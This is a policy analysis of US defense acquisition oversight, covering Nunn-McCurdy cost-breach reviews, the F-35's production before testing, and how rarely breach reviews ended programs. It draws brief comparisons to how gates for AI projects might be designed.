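However, the Pentagon may replace the original baseline after a critical breach, so a surviving program can start again from a higher figure. If the plane in the example got a new original baseline of $155 million, its unit cost could rise to almost $194 million before another critical breach. If the Pentagon then raised the current baseline in steps, as before, the cost could reach about $232 million. The price would then be more than double the first estimate, although each review would have covered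 growth of at most about 50 percent.

### What follows a critical breach

The program manager sends the service's acquisition chief a unit-cost report every quarter, or immediately if there is good reason to suspect a breach. If the acquisition chief and then the service secretary agree that a breach has occurred, the service notifies Congress. The U.S. Code's *Breach of significant cost growth threshold or critical cost growth threshold* then requires the Pentagon to send a detailed report on the increase and the steps it is taking to control the cost, and requires nothing more for a significant breach.

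Under the U.S. Code, when a program has a critical breach, the Secretary of Defense first consults the military council that reviews weapon requirements and determines the root causes of the cost growth. The Secretary then reassesses the program with help from the cost assessment director. They estimate the cost of finishing it as planned, the cost with reasonable changes to the requirements, and the rough cost of alternatives. They also consider how much money the Pentagon would have to take from other programs to cover the increase.

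The Secretary must then terminate the program unless he or she sends Congress a written certification within 60 days of the date when the detailed report is due. The certification has to state that:

1. the program is essential to national security;
2. no alternative would provide acceptable capability at less cost;
3. the cost assessment director has found the new unit-cost estimates reasonable;
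4. the program is a higher priority than the programs that will lose money to pay for it;
5. its management structure is adequate to control unit cost.

Congress added the fourth condition in 2009, along with the presumption of termination. The older freeze on money for major contracts remains in the law. The certification must now come with the root-cause analysis and the evidence for each of the five findings, so Congress has much more to examine than a signed assurance.

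The Secretary can overcome the presumption of termination without anyone else's approval. Congress receives the certification but does not vote on it. Only the third condition depends on a finding by another official, who also works for the Secretary. The first depends on how much the country needs the weapon, so a badly run program can meet it as easily as a well-run one. The fifth requires the Secretary to vouch for managers soon after a large overrun, although the Secretary can replace them first.

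None of the five conditions requires the system to be safe. This makes sense in a law about cost, but it limits what an AI project could borrow. If a state AGI project had to meet only these conditions, its leaders could continue with a dangerous model as long as they considered it essential, affordable and well managed.

If the program survives, the Secretary must restructure it to address the causes of the cost growth and cancel its most recent milestone approval, along with any certification that went with it. Because of the breach, the program then needs a new milestone approval before it can sign a new contract, use an option in an existing one or otherwise expand a contract's scope. The Pentagon must also hold regular reviews and tell Congress which other programs lost funding.

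As an exception to the limit on contracts, the milestone decision authority may personally allow a contract action that is necessary to restructure the program "without unnecessarily wasting resources." This could be sensible if, for example, a short gap in orders would close a supplier that the restructured program still needs. But the managers of a large program can often argue that a pause would waste money, so the exception could cover a lot of work. Work already under contract can also continue unless the Pentagon changes or ends it. A program may therefore still employ thousands of people without a valid milestone approval.

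The process is also slow. The Congressional Research Service calculated in 2016 that up to 255 days, or 285 in some fiscal quarters, could pass between when a program manager first had good reason to suspect a critical breach and when the Secretary certified the program. GAO found that nearly 40 percent of the breaches from 1997 through 2009 came after a decision to begin production, when a program had fewer options for restructuring. In 2024 Congress told the Pentagon to apply the critical-breach process to highly sensitive classified programs as well, once they reach full development.

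### When a smaller order raises the unit cost

A program can have a critical breach even if nothing has gone wrong with the weapon. Suppose a missile costs $10 billion to develop and $100 million a unit to produce. If the Pentagon plans to buy 100, the total is $20 billion, or $200 million each. If it then decides it needs only 50, the total falls to $15 billion, but the average rises to $300 million because the development cost is spread over half as many missiles. That 50 percent increase is a critical breach against either baseline, even though the procurement unit cost has not changed.

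The Army, for example, cut its planned order of Excalibur artillery shells from 30,000 to 6,264 after reviewing how many it needed. According to GAO, unit cost rose by nearly 200 percent while the program's total cost fell by 36 percent, to $1.6 billion.

In December 2011 Congress created an exception for cases like this. The milestone decision authority must find in writing, using the root-cause analysis, that unit cost would have grown by no more than 5 percent over the current baseline or 10 percent over the original if the quantity had not changed. The change also cannot have been a response to rising cost, delay or trouble meeting the requirements. A program that qualifies keeps its milestone approval and avoids the contract limits and the extra reviews. The Secretary must still certify it, so the presumption of termination remains.

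The second test matters because a service often buys fewer units when a weapon becomes too expensive. The higher average cost is then partly a result of poor performance, even if the smaller order pushes the program over the threshold. The Navy cut its DDG-1000 destroyer program from 10 ships to 3, and the Pentagon's summary for Congress attributed the breach to the smaller order, not poor performance. The root-cause analysis also found that the program had taken on 10 new technologies, 4 of them immature when it began. Pentagon officials drafting the proposal for the exception told GAO that Excalibur would qualify but the destroyer would not, because its order was cut partly over concerns about affordability.

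The analysis has also exposed a weak excuse from a program that bought more units rather than fewer. The Army blamed a breach in its Apache helicopter upgrade on a decision to add 56 newly built aircraft, which cost more than upgraded old ones. The Pentagon's own cost analysts estimated that the program would have had a critical breach even without the new aircraft. This case is good evidence for the 2009 requirement to investigate causes, because earlier reports to Congress mostly sorted the reasons for cost growth into general categories.

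GAO suggested tracking research and development costs separately, because they do not depend on how many units the Pentagon buys. When it applied the original-baseline thresholds to those costs alone, it found nine programs with critical cost growth and four with significant growth, none of which had breached under the law. Development also comes before most production spending, so officials using this measure could spot cost growth while stopping a program would still save most of the money.

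## The F-35 and production before testing, 2001-2024

The F-35 fighter is the Pentagon's most expensive weapon program. Lockheed Martin began producing it in 2006, but the Pentagon did not approve full-rate production, the gate that is supposed to control production, until March 2024. By then the company had delivered more than 990 aircraft.

### Orders that outran the tests

The Pentagon approved full development of the F-35, then called the Joint Strike Fighter, in October 2001. It wanted one version for the Air Force, one that could land vertically for the Marine Corps, and one for the Navy's carriers. According to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2012), the Pentagon planned to acquire 2,866 aircraft for $233 billion, with heavy overlap between development, testing and production. It expected the first production aircraft in 2008 and full-rate production in 2012.

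Officials accepted the overlap because they believed that modern design tools and simulations would catch most faults before the plane flew, so flight tests would confirm the design and rarely change it. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* report of March 2009 found that the program planned to do only 17 percent of its verification through flight testing, although nobody had shown that other methods could replace so much flying.

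GAO had been warning about the overlap between testing and production since 2005. According to its March 2007 report *Joint Strike Fighter*, the Pentagon took no direct action on GAO's advice and considered further limits on production unnecessary. Congress, however, reduced the first orders.

The table compares US orders with the progress of flight testing. The planned shares come from Pentagon data that GAO published in 2007. The 2009 and 2010 results are forecasts that GAO gave Congress in May 2009. The last figure, for November 2012, comes from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office.

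| Fiscal year | US aircraft ordered to date | Flight testing planned by then | Flight testing done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2 | 1% | under 1% |
| 2008 | 14 | 3% | under 1% |
| 2009 | 28 | 13% | 2% (forecast) |
| 2010 | 58 | 35% | 9% (forecast) |
| 2011 | 90 | 56% | 21% |
| 2012 | 121 | 77% | 34% |

The forecasts may have been generous, because the program flew only 10 percent of the test flights it had planned for 2009. Even so, they show that the program kept buying planes on schedule long after testing had fallen behind. The 2007 plan called for 60 aircraft by fiscal 2010, and the Pentagon ordered 58, but testing had reached about a quarter of its planned level.

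The Pentagon later cut its near-term orders three years in a row. In 2002 it had planned to buy 1,591 aircraft through 2017, and by 2012 it had reduced that number to 365. But the test schedule kept slipping, so the number of aircraft GAO expected the Pentagon to order before flight testing ended still rose, from 273 in May 2009 to 365 in 2012. Those 365 aircraft would cost $69 billion.

### The 2010 breach and Kendall's verdict

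In February 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates restructured the program, adding time, money and aircraft for testing and removing 122 planes from near-term orders. The new cost estimates put the program over the legal limit on cost growth, and in March the Pentagon declared a critical breach. The average cost of an aircraft, including development, had risen from $81 million in 2001 to $156 million, without adjusting for inflation.

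The Pentagon certified the program in June 2010 and withdrew its approval for full development, as the cost-breach law required. It postponed the new approval several times before granting it in late March 2012, so the F-35 spent about 21 months in development without a valid approval. During that time the program flew hundreds of test flights, and in 2011 the Pentagon started the fifth production lot before it had agreed on a final price. Withdrawing the approval forced the Pentagon to make a more realistic plan but did not stop production.

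Gates also put the Marine Corps version on "probation" in January 2011, for up to two years, because of technical problems that could add weight and cost. The Pentagon ended the probation after one year. According to the program office, engineers had by then fixed two of the five problems and had temporary fixes for the other three.

The new baseline, set in 2012, was $395.7 billion, 42 percent above the one from 2007. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) gives a December 2023 estimate of $485.2 billion, which is 23 percent above the 2012 baseline and 108 percent above the original estimate. These totals include inflation and later upgrades, so they are not the unit-cost measure in the law.

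In February 2012, shortly before the Pentagon renewed the approval, its acting acquisition chief, Frank Kendall, called the decision to start production so early "acquisition malpractice" (Breaking Defense, 2012). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Kendall blamed optimistic predictions that the design tools and simulations were so good that testing would find few problems.

Kendall's claim that production had started "years before the first test flight" seems exaggerated. Production began in 2006, and The War Zone's *F-35 Cleared For Full-Rate Production 17 Years After Its First Flight* implies that the first flight was at about that time. His broader criticism is sound, since the Pentagon had ordered 58 aircraft by the time it expected to finish 9 percent of flight testing. But nobody could reverse the mistake he described. By 2012 the Pentagon had good reason to finish the tests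 and slow the orders, but much less reason to abandon a plane that three services were counting on.

### The cost of fixing finished aircraft

By early 2012 the Pentagon had incurred at least $373 million in costs to correct faults in F-35s it had already bought. That was about $6 million per plane if all of it went to the 63 planes in the first four lots, which included some for foreign partners. One fault appeared in durability tests, when a rib at the root of the wing cracked. All 63 planes needed a modification, and the Air Force planes needed it before they had flown 574 hours of a required life of 8,000.

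GAO separately counted more than $1 billion in contract overruns on the first four lots. The government's share was $672 million, or about $11 million a plane.

The $373 million is small compared with a program of almost $400 billion, and a supporter of early production could call it a reasonable price for saving time. But the program had finished only 21 percent of its flight testing at that point, and the hardest tests were still to come. The figure also leaves out the disruption in the factory, where GAO expected a stream of design changes to continue into 2019.

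The full cost of repairs is unknown, apparently even to the program office. Every production lot has included aircraft with major departures from the contract specifications. GAO found 830 different departures, of which 475 were still unresolved in March 2025, some after 15 years. Program officials mostly attributed them to the decision to develop and produce the plane at the same time. Their database did not record what each fix would cost or how long it would take, because that information was spread across hundreds of documents. In June 2025 the program requested more than $283 million, partly to correct some of these defects.

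### Why the full-rate decision mattered so little

The Pentagon had moved its target for full-rate production from 2012 to 2013, then to 2016 and 2019. The last delay came from a missing simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment. According to Defense One (2024), the F-35 had to complete 64 scored combat scenarios in this simulator. The program had trouble integrating the plane with it and did not finish the runs until September 2023. DOT&E published the required test report in February 2024.

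On March 12, 2024, William LaPlante, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, approved Milestone C and full-rate production together, according to the Department of Defense's *F-35 Program Achieves Milestone C and Full-Rate Production* (2024). Milestone C normally comes before low-rate production, but Lockheed had already delivered more than 990 F-35s by then, Breaking Defense reported.

The program got that far by buying aircraft in annual lots. Each lot counted as low-rate production, so the missing test report did not block it. In 2012 the Pentagon planned 11 of these lots, but by 2021 Lockheed was delivering the thirteenth. The label was partly accurate, because the Pentagon had once expected to buy more than 200 planes a year after testing and never reached that rate. But the program never had to stop and wait for the evidence. If LaPlante had refused in 2024, the F-35 would have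 stayed in low-rate production, where it had already spent 18 years. An AI project could get around a gate the same way if its rules covered full deployment but let it train and use models in the meantime.

The approval did not noticeably speed up deliveries either. Lockheed delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late, against a yearly demand of 153.

Other programs also kept buying while their production decisions were late. The longest delay in DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) was for the Army's Patriot PAC-3 missile. Operational tests in 2002 showed that it did not meet all of its key requirements, so officials put off the full-rate decision. The Army went on buying missiles two years' worth at a time, and by 2014 the decision was at least 15 years late. The full-rate decision for the Air Force's Reaper drone slipped by more than seven years without affecting deliveries.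 The Navy bought every ship in its LPD 17 class while the production milestone was late, and the Pentagon eventually canceled the milestone. A count of delayed approvals would therefore greatly overstate how much the gate restricted buying.

### When the services refused delivery

In July 2023 the military services stopped accepting new F-35s because Technology Refresh 3 was not ready. The latest planes were supposed to have this $1.9 billion package of new computers and software, which was needed for later upgrades. Lockheed stored the planes at its own facilities, up to 110 of them according to The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026).

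LaPlante signed the full-rate approval during this halt, as Rosenberg (2024) noted. The test report behind the approval mainly covered an older configuration, and a separate annex covered the testing done by then on the next upgrade. The Pentagon had waited years for evidence about the F-35, but by the time it arrived, the factory was building a version that the services would not accept.

The services could refuse unfinished planes without a new milestone, leaving Lockheed to store them. But Lockheed kept building planes, and the growing number in storage soon became a problem for the government too. In July 2024 the program began accepting planes that could fly but not fight. Officials told GAO that leaving potentially more than 100 aircraft at contractor sites was too risky. General James Hecker, who commanded US air forces in Europe, still warned, "Don't think that the TR-3 problems are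 over" (Losey, 2024, *F-35 deliveries resume, but upgrade delays have ripple effects*).

The halt did change the terms of payment. The program withheld about $5 million for each unfinished plane and would release some of it when Lockheed met certain goals, such as showing that the weapons worked. By May 2025 the program had accepted 174 unfinished planes, which at that rate would mean about $870 million withheld. That gave Lockheed a strong reason to finish the software. But the program weakened this pressure by redirecting more than $200 million in bonuses for on-time delivery that Lockheed was not going to earn. Lockheed could instead receive the money for work such as improving its software labs and fixing the new equipment.

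The services still did not get what they had held out for. DOT&E found that Lockheed delivered no combat-capable planes with the new package in fiscal 2025, and the services used the unfinished ones for training. Their refusal had stopped deliveries for a year, which was more forceful than anything the formal gate had done. But it came after the Pentagon had ordered the planes and Lockheed had built them, so holding out longer would mostly have meant more parked aircraft.

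### The case for concurrency

A defender of concurrency could start with urgency, as Schriever did in the 1950s. If the Pentagon had bought no production aircraft until the simulator tests were over, the United States and its allies would have had almost no F-35s in late 2023, and pilots would have kept flying older fighters. GAO agrees that every month of delay in a weapon program leaves troops with less capable equipment. Banning all production until the tests were over would have been a mistake, especially since the final delay had more to do with the simulator than with the plane.

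Urgency is a weaker defense of the Pentagon's decision to buy F-35s before testing them fully. The 2001 plan promised the first combat-ready squadrons between 2010 and 2012, but by 2014 DOT&E put the delay at up to six years. Buying early did not make the design work sooner. Testing is also usually not to blame for delays. Among 115 delayed programs, DOT&E found 87 in which testing had uncovered a performance problem that needed fixing, compared with 26 in which the testing itself had gone wrong. Time argued in *The Pentagon’s Top Weapons Buyer Wrote This Headline* that no foreign threat had justified the rush and that the services should have improved their older fighters while they waited.

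Another argument for starting production before testing ends is that steady orders keep skilled workers and suppliers in place, and workers get faster with practice. AIN's *Lockheed Martin Answers Critics Of F-35 Program* (2012) reports Lockheed's claim that the cost of an F-35 fell more than 46 percent between the first lot and the fourth. Some of that drop would have happened on any program, since the first lot contained only two planes, and the figure excludes development costs. The long production run also did not make the line reliable. In 2023, Lockheed delivered 91 percent of its aircraft late, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* report of May 2024, and parts shortages continued into 2025.

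Engineers can also learn things from early aircraft that they cannot learn in a laboratory. Five production planes had joined the test program by the end of 2011, and maintenance crews later found some of the defects. But many others emerged in durability testing, which simulates years of use and does not require a large fleet. Finding a fault is also useful only if someone fixes it, and more than half of the known departures from the specifications were still unresolved in 2025.

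These arguments justify a small early run much better than one of hundreds of planes. A few dozen aircraft would probably have kept the factory working and supplied the testers, and the Pentagon could have tied each larger order to a test result. That would have delayed some squadrons, as GAO acknowledged when it assessed the cuts of 2010 to 2012, but it would have given officials several chances to slow down while few planes needed repairs. The program has since run into the same difficulty with Block 4, the current set of upgrades. In testimony to Congress in spring 2024, the F-35 Joint Program Office (2024) called the overlap between development and production the "most critical challenge" for Block 4.

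### The program in 2025 and 2026

As of GAO's 2025 report, Block 4 was more than $6 billion over its original estimate and at least five years late, and the Pentagon planned to include fewer new capabilities. The total cost of buying and operating the fleet had passed $2 trillion.

The planes already in service have also become less dependable. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time an F-35 could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal 2025, and the share of time it could perform all of them fell from 38 to 25 percent. Spare parts were a major cause, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* (June 2026) says Air Force officials also attributed part of the 2025 decline to the planes they had accepted with unfinished software. The newer jets still could not fly in combat when that article was published.

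GAO finished its next annual report on F-35 production that same month, but the Pentagon blocked its release. Officials had decided that the report contained controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but has restricted distribution (South China Morning Post, 2026, *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time in over 20 years*). Congress's four defense committees received the report. Britain, which flies the F-35, had not seen it by September (Allison, 2026, *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*).

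## How many programs the cost-breach reviews stopped, 1997-2026

The F-35's 2010 breach was one of 59 critical breaches that the Pentagon reported between 1997 and 2021. The reviews that followed ended at most four programs, or about 7 percent. Officials can end major programs. Nearly a fifth of those that entered full development between 1965 and 2009 never produced a weapon for regular use. But the cancellations came mostly when budgets were falling, and few resulted from a cost-breach review.

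### Three overlapping counts

The best count for the early years is in a 2011 GAO study, which starts in 1997, the first year in the Pentagon's database. Of the 134 major programs it counted through 2009, 47 had at least one breach, and 18 of those had more than one. There were 74 breaches in total, 39 of them critical. The Space Based Infrared System High, a missile-warning satellite program, had four breaches.

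The Congressional Research Service counted 37 breaches from 2007 through 2015, 24 of them critical. The Pentagon's own figures, which the Congressional Research Service published in 2025, show 24 breaches in the ten years from 2012, half of them critical. Because the periods overlap, adding the three totals would count some breaches twice. Using the Congressional Research Service's figures only for 2010 and 2011 gives a continuous series:

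| Years | Source of the count | Breaches | Critical breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997-2009 | GAO | 74 | 39 |
| 2010-2011 | Congressional Research Service | 12 | 8 |
| 2012-2021 | Pentagon | 24 | 12 |
| 1997-2021 | All three | 110 | 59 |

GAO and the Congressional Research Service both found 17 breaches for 2007 through 2009, so they seem to have counted similarly. They disagree about one of the 17, the breach on the Navy's E-2D radar plane, which the Pentagon first reported as significant and soon reclassified as critical. The total number of critical breaches may therefore be 60.

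The yearly figures are a less reliable guide to how well programs were doing. The most breaches, 17, came in 2005, but 13 of those were against the original baseline, a comparison Congress had just added. The Pentagon reported 11 breaches in 2001 after none in 2000. It had skipped its full annual report to Congress during the change of president, so some older cost growth may have been reported late. The new administration also decided to fund several programs at higher, independent estimates, which pushed them over the threshold without any change to the weapons.

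The public record after 2021 is incomplete. The Air Force reported a critical breach on the Sentinel missile in January 2024. *MH-139 Suffers 'Critical' Cost Breach; Sentinel 'Halfway' Through Its Review*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes another that the Air Force reported on the MH-139 helicopter that spring. The Pentagon chose to continue Sentinel and rescinded its Milestone B approval, Janes reported. GAO's July 2026 assessment still includes the MH-139. These two breaches bring the known total of critical breaches since 1997 to at least 61. There could be more, because the latest full set of program cost reports available to GAO in 2026 dated from December 2023.

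### The four terminations

The Congressional Research Service names four programs that the Pentagon ended after a critical breach. The first was the Navy Area program, a ship-based defense against ballistic missiles, canceled in December 2001. The Pentagon said the breach was part of the reason, but GAO puts more weight on poor performance and on the further cost and schedule problems officials expected.

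The Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter is the clearest case. The Army expected to start production quickly because Bell Helicopter would already be building the airframe for commercial customers. Those sales never came, and the helicopter's cost rose. Congress learned of the critical breach in July 2008, and John Young, the under secretary for acquisition, canceled the program soon afterward, after consulting senior Army officials. The Army secretary publicly defended the decision, saying that the original cost and schedule were "no longer valid." Even here, the review did not force a service to give up a weapon that it still wanted on those terms.

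The VH-71 presidential helicopter is harder to classify. The Congressional Research Service lists it among programs terminated after a 2009 law made termination the default. But Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in April 2009, the month before the law took effect, that he intended to end the program, so the new default cannot explain his decision. GAO considered it unclear whether the breach led to the termination, and said the same of four other programs that breached and later ended, including the Army's Comanche helicopter and its Land Warrior equipment for foot soldiers.

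The fourth program was the Ground Mobile Radio, part of a family of military radios called the Joint Tactical Radio System. It had a breach in 2007 and a critical breach in 2011. The Pentagon then terminated it.

The termination rate depends on the period and on how strictly one attributes a termination to the review:

| Period and test | Critical breaches | Terminations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
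| 1997-2009, programs that GAO says the Pentagon did not recertify | 39 | 2 | 5% |
| 2007-2015, terminations that the Congressional Research Service links to a breach | 24 | 3 | 13% |
| 1997-2021, all four terminations | 59 | 4 | 7% |

Other published figures are less accurate. In a 2011 Federal News Radio report on GAO's study, Serbu wrote that the law had ended only one program in 14 years. GAO had said that only one of the programs with *repeat* breaches failed to win recertification, and it named the Navy Area program separately. A watchdog group's fact sheet, POGO's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, says that 37 programs had breaches after 2007 and that only four were terminated through the law. There were actually 37 breaches across 31 programs, and one of the four terminations happened in 2001. The correct figure for those years is three terminations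 among 31 programs, or about 10 percent. Many of those programs had only significant breaches, which never put them at risk of termination under the law.

There is no clear rise in the termination rate after 2009, when Congress added a presumption of termination that should have increased it. Of the 33 critical breaches that occurred from 1997 through 2008, 3 led to a termination, compared with 1 of the 26 that occurred from 2009 through 2021. Moving the VH-71 into the later group makes the two rates about equal. With so few terminations, a modest effect could easily go unnoticed, but a strong one would probably be visible.

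No source names a termination resulting from a breach review after 2011. POGO still put the total number of terminations at four after the Sentinel decision of July 2024, but it relied on the Congressional Research Service's 2016 report and may not have looked for later cases. If that total is right, the Pentagon has let the program continue after every critical breach since 2012, of which there have been at least 14.

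Certification can look fairly routine. On one day in June 2010, the Pentagon told Congress that it would continue the F-35, a military communications satellite and an Army system for protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The satellite's cost had grown mainly because of a long production break between two batches. Canceling the satellite would not have undone that increase, and officials could reasonably conclude that the next satellites were still worth their price.

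The timing of breaches also favors continuing a program. Of the 37 breaches from 2007 through 2015, 20 came after production had begun, as did more than half of those in the following years. By then the Pentagon has already paid for most of the development. The decision depends on the cost of the remaining units, which may compare well with the cost of starting over even if the whole program was a bad bargain. A low termination rate is therefore partly what one would expect from sensible officials who have to decide late. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's second-ranking acquisition official, told the Senate in 2011 that the Pentagon had spent years developing unaffordable weapons and faced up to the cost "way too late," only around the time of a breach.

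### How programs usually end

McNicol (2017), in *Influences on the Timing and Frequency of Cancellations and Truncations*, extended his team's 2015 count of cancellations to 312 major programs that entered full development from fiscal 1965 through 2009. Of these, 58 (19 percent) ended without producing weapons for regular use. The Army had the highest rate at 23 percent and the Navy the lowest at 14 percent, but the differences among the services were not statistically significant.

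The 7 percent is not directly comparable with McNicol's 19 percent, because the 19 percent covers a program's whole life and the 7 percent covers only the outcome of one review. A program that survives its review can still end later. At least 7 of the 47 programs on GAO's list (15 percent) had ended by early 2011, for whatever reason, which is not far from McNicol's figure for all programs. A breach does not seem to have made a program much more likely to end, even though programs with critical breaches are in trouble by definition. However, officials could still cancel some of the 47 in later years.

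Falling budgets again mattered far more than the review system. McNicol found two clusters of cancellations, 21 programs in fiscal 1986 through 1994 and 11 in fiscal 2009 through 2013. Procurement funding fell by about 65 percent during the first and 45 percent during the second. Officials canceled an average of 2.3 programs a year in those 14 years and about two every three years in the other 38. Under a simple model, the probability of so many cancellations was 0.3 percent for the first cluster and 4 percent for the second. As in the 2015 study, the review system made no clear difference, except perhaps for programs approved in fiscal 1987 through 1989.

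High cost growth did not determine whether a program was canceled either. McNicol had cost figures for 156 completed programs. Unit costs had grown by at least 50 percent in 43 of them, and had at least doubled in nine. Among the 25 canceled programs with usable figures, only 10 had growth of at least 50 percent, and unit costs had fallen in five. These figures probably understate growth in the canceled programs, because their last reports came out before all the cost increases were known. Even so, completed programs with growth of at least 50 percent outnumbered canceled programs known to have had it by more than four to one.

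The Secretary's office and the military services again initiated most of the cancellations, but Congress accounted for 17 percent and the White House for 7 percent. McNicol warns that a service sometimes cancels a program because it expects the Secretary or Congress to do so anyway, and acting first gives it a better chance of keeping the money for something else. A review could have influenced such a decision without appearing in the official explanation.

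Gates's 2009 decisions belong to the second cluster. He canceled the Future Combat Systems vehicles before their required review, and he canceled the VH-71 in the same round of budget decisions. Even if the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, the VH-71 and the Ground Mobile Radio all fall within fiscal 2009 through 2013, most of the 11 cancellations in those years had no known connection to a breach review. *Why Major Acquisition Programs Fail*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSBA, estimated that aborted programs had cost $46 billion in about the decade before 2012.

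Counting only cancellations also misses programs that ended early after producing some weapons. In 24 of the 162 completed programs in McNicol's data, the Pentagon bought less than half the planned number. The Air Force bought 29 percent of the F-22 fighters it had planned when development began. McNicol found no clear line between a deep cut and a cancellation. Including the deep cuts could make the Pentagon look more willing to stop programs than the count of 58 does, but these cuts did not cluster in years of falling budgets as the cancellations did.

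### The terminations of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 an executive order told the Pentagon to review its major programs and consider canceling those more than 15 percent behind schedule or over cost. Its thresholds were stricter than those of the cost-breach law, which ignores delays and puts a program at risk of cancellation only after 25 percent cost growth. But the order required only one review of the portfolio, and programs could continue without waiting for approval. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the results. GAO's account of the three large programs that ended or were about to end around that time does not mention the review, and there is another explanation for each program's end.

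The Army ended its program for the M-10 Booker, an armored vehicle with a large gun, after more than seven years of development. The decision followed an April 30, 2025, memorandum in which the Secretary of Defense told the Army to stop buying obsolete systems and cut back redundant programs. Officials expected to pay about $65 million to close out the contract. The program ended because leaders changed their minds about what the Army needed, and GAO describes no milestone or breach review that prompted the decision.

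The Navy exercised contract options worth more than $3.4 billion to build six Constellation frigates before it had finished the basic and functional design, according to GAO's June 2026 report on waste. Construction then stalled as the design kept changing. In November 2025 the Secretary of the Navy cut the planned class from 20 ships to two and stopped work on four of the six under contract. By March 2026 the last two were also under review, and the Navy planned to spend $2 billion on other work for the shipyard and on training and keeping its workers. The decision came from the head of the service that wanted the ship, after GAO had publicly criticized the unfinished design for years. If the Navy had acted on the same evidence earlier and refused to sign construction contracts, it would have had far less steel to scrap.

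The new ground control system for GPS satellites, known as OCX, is the only one of the three known to have had a cost breach. Raytheon won the contract in 2010 and was supposed to deliver the system in 2016. Instead, DefenseScoop (2026) reported, the program had a cost breach that year and the Pentagon let it continue, and it ran for another ten years.

According to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control*, the service accepted OCX, the new GPS ground control system, in July 2025 after years of factory testing. Only then did it begin extensive tests of the software with the rest of the GPS network. The tests revealed problems that a Space Force commander said "would put current GPS military and civilian capabilities at risk." The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancellation in late 2025, and the Pentagon's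 top acquisition official agreed to cancel the program on April 17, 2026, according to Inside GNSS's *Space Force Terminates GPS Next Generation Ground Control Program After $6.27 Billion*. That article puts total spending at $6.27 billion, while GAO puts it at more than $7 billion.

OCX is the closest case to a gate working as intended. An official with authority over the program looked at evidence from realistic tests and refused to put a faulty system into use, although the government had already accepted and paid for it. The Space Force could refuse because the old control system still worked. It will keep upgrading that system and give up full use of some advanced features on satellites already in orbit. The 2016 breach review mainly covered whether the program was essential, affordable and manageable. The integration tests that eventually led to the program's end were still nine years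 away, so the review could not use their results.

### The case that the law deters

The low termination rate could still reflect deterrence, if managers controlled costs to avoid a review. Breaches did become less common, averaging 5.7 a year from 1997 through 2009 by GAO's figures and 2.4 a year for the decade from 2012 by the Pentagon's.

Part of that drop comes from unusual years in the earlier period. Leaving out 2001, 2005 and 2006, when reporting or the law had changed, lowers the earlier average to 3.6 a year, which still leaves a decline of about a third. This correction is generous, since some programs were surely doing badly in those years too.

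The breach rules could also plausibly deter cost growth. By 2011 the Pentagon's Joint Staff had begun reviewing some programs once their cost was 10 percent over the current baseline or 25 percent over the original, well before a critical breach. Officials believed these reviews could prevent breaches but told GAO it was too early to know. The main threat to managers may also be the breach process itself rather than termination. A manager facing a critical breach can expect months of investigation, a canceled milestone approval and limits on new contracts, and has reason to avoid these even if the program is almost certain to survive.

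An early warning can also change a program. DOT&E's *B-52 Radar Modernization Program (RMP)* describes the Air Force's response to a significant breach in spring 2025. The law required only a report, but the Air Force restructured the program to deliver a basic radar first and put off other features. A count of terminations would not include this change. The restructuring may also mean that crews wait longer for capabilities that the original price was supposed to cover.

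But managers can avoid a breach without making a weapon cheaper. The Congressional Research Service cites a press report that the Marine Corps cut its planned purchase of new AH-1Z attack helicopters from 105 to 58. The program manager reportedly said the aim was to avoid a critical breach. This could be deterrence, since the program spent less, or a way of keeping bad news from Congress, and the tally of breaches doesn't distinguish the two.

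The way the Pentagon groups its purchases also keeps some cost growth out of the count. By 2016 the estimated procurement costs of the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had risen by about 23 and 24 percent since the fiscal 2008 budget, but the carriers formed a single program, which had not breached as a whole. The GAO count also leaves out the Missile Defense Agency, because the agency's programs did not report breaches under the law.

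The Congressional Research Service lists several other possible reasons for the decline, including tight budgets, fewer new programs, better cost estimates and the earlier cancellation of troubled programs. If Gates and others had just removed some of the worst programs, the remaining ones would breach less often even if nobody behaved differently. A more realistic first estimate also reduces measured growth without reducing the final price. A plane that costs $150 million is in critical breach if its original baseline was $100 million, but not if it was $140 million. Better estimates still help officials know what they are approving, but the credit for that belongs to the people who check the estimate at Milestone B. Few analysts attributed the improvement to the cost-breach law itself.

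Of the 72 major programs with cost data in GAO's 2026 assessment, 46 reported a higher total cost than a year earlier. These increases are not necessarily breaches, because some of the programs were buying more units and the law does not define a breach by total cost. But they do not suggest that fear of a review is generally holding costs down.

### Cost growth that begins at Milestone B

McNicol's 2018 study is a better test of deterrence because it measures weapons' final costs rather than the number of breaches the Pentagon reported. It also adjusts for changes in the number of units, which distort the legal measure.

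Cost growth fell sharply after David Packard's 1969 reforms, but McNicol found no further statistically significant fall from any policy change between fiscal 1980 and 2009. That period includes the original cost-breach law of 1982 and the stricter baseline rule of 2006. McNicol did not test the law separately, and his data end too early to judge the 2009 version. But if the prospect of a breach had strongly discouraged cost growth in the law's first 25 years, the effect should have appeared in his figures. Unit costs grew by an average of 37 percent in the 45 completed programs that entered full development from fiscal 1987 through 2002, and by more than half in twelve of them.

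His breakdown of that growth suggests why the law could do so little to limit it. Using a database that Pentagon analysts kept for 20 years, he attributed about 12 of the 37 percentage points to deliberate changes, such as adding capabilities. Another 21 points came from unrealistic assumptions in the plan that officials approved at Milestone B. Poor management and outside events after that date accounted for only about 4 points. These estimates are rough, but the gap between 21 and 4 is large. A manager who fears a review can try to run the program better, but that affects only the smaller share, because the unrealistic assumptions are already in the approved plan.

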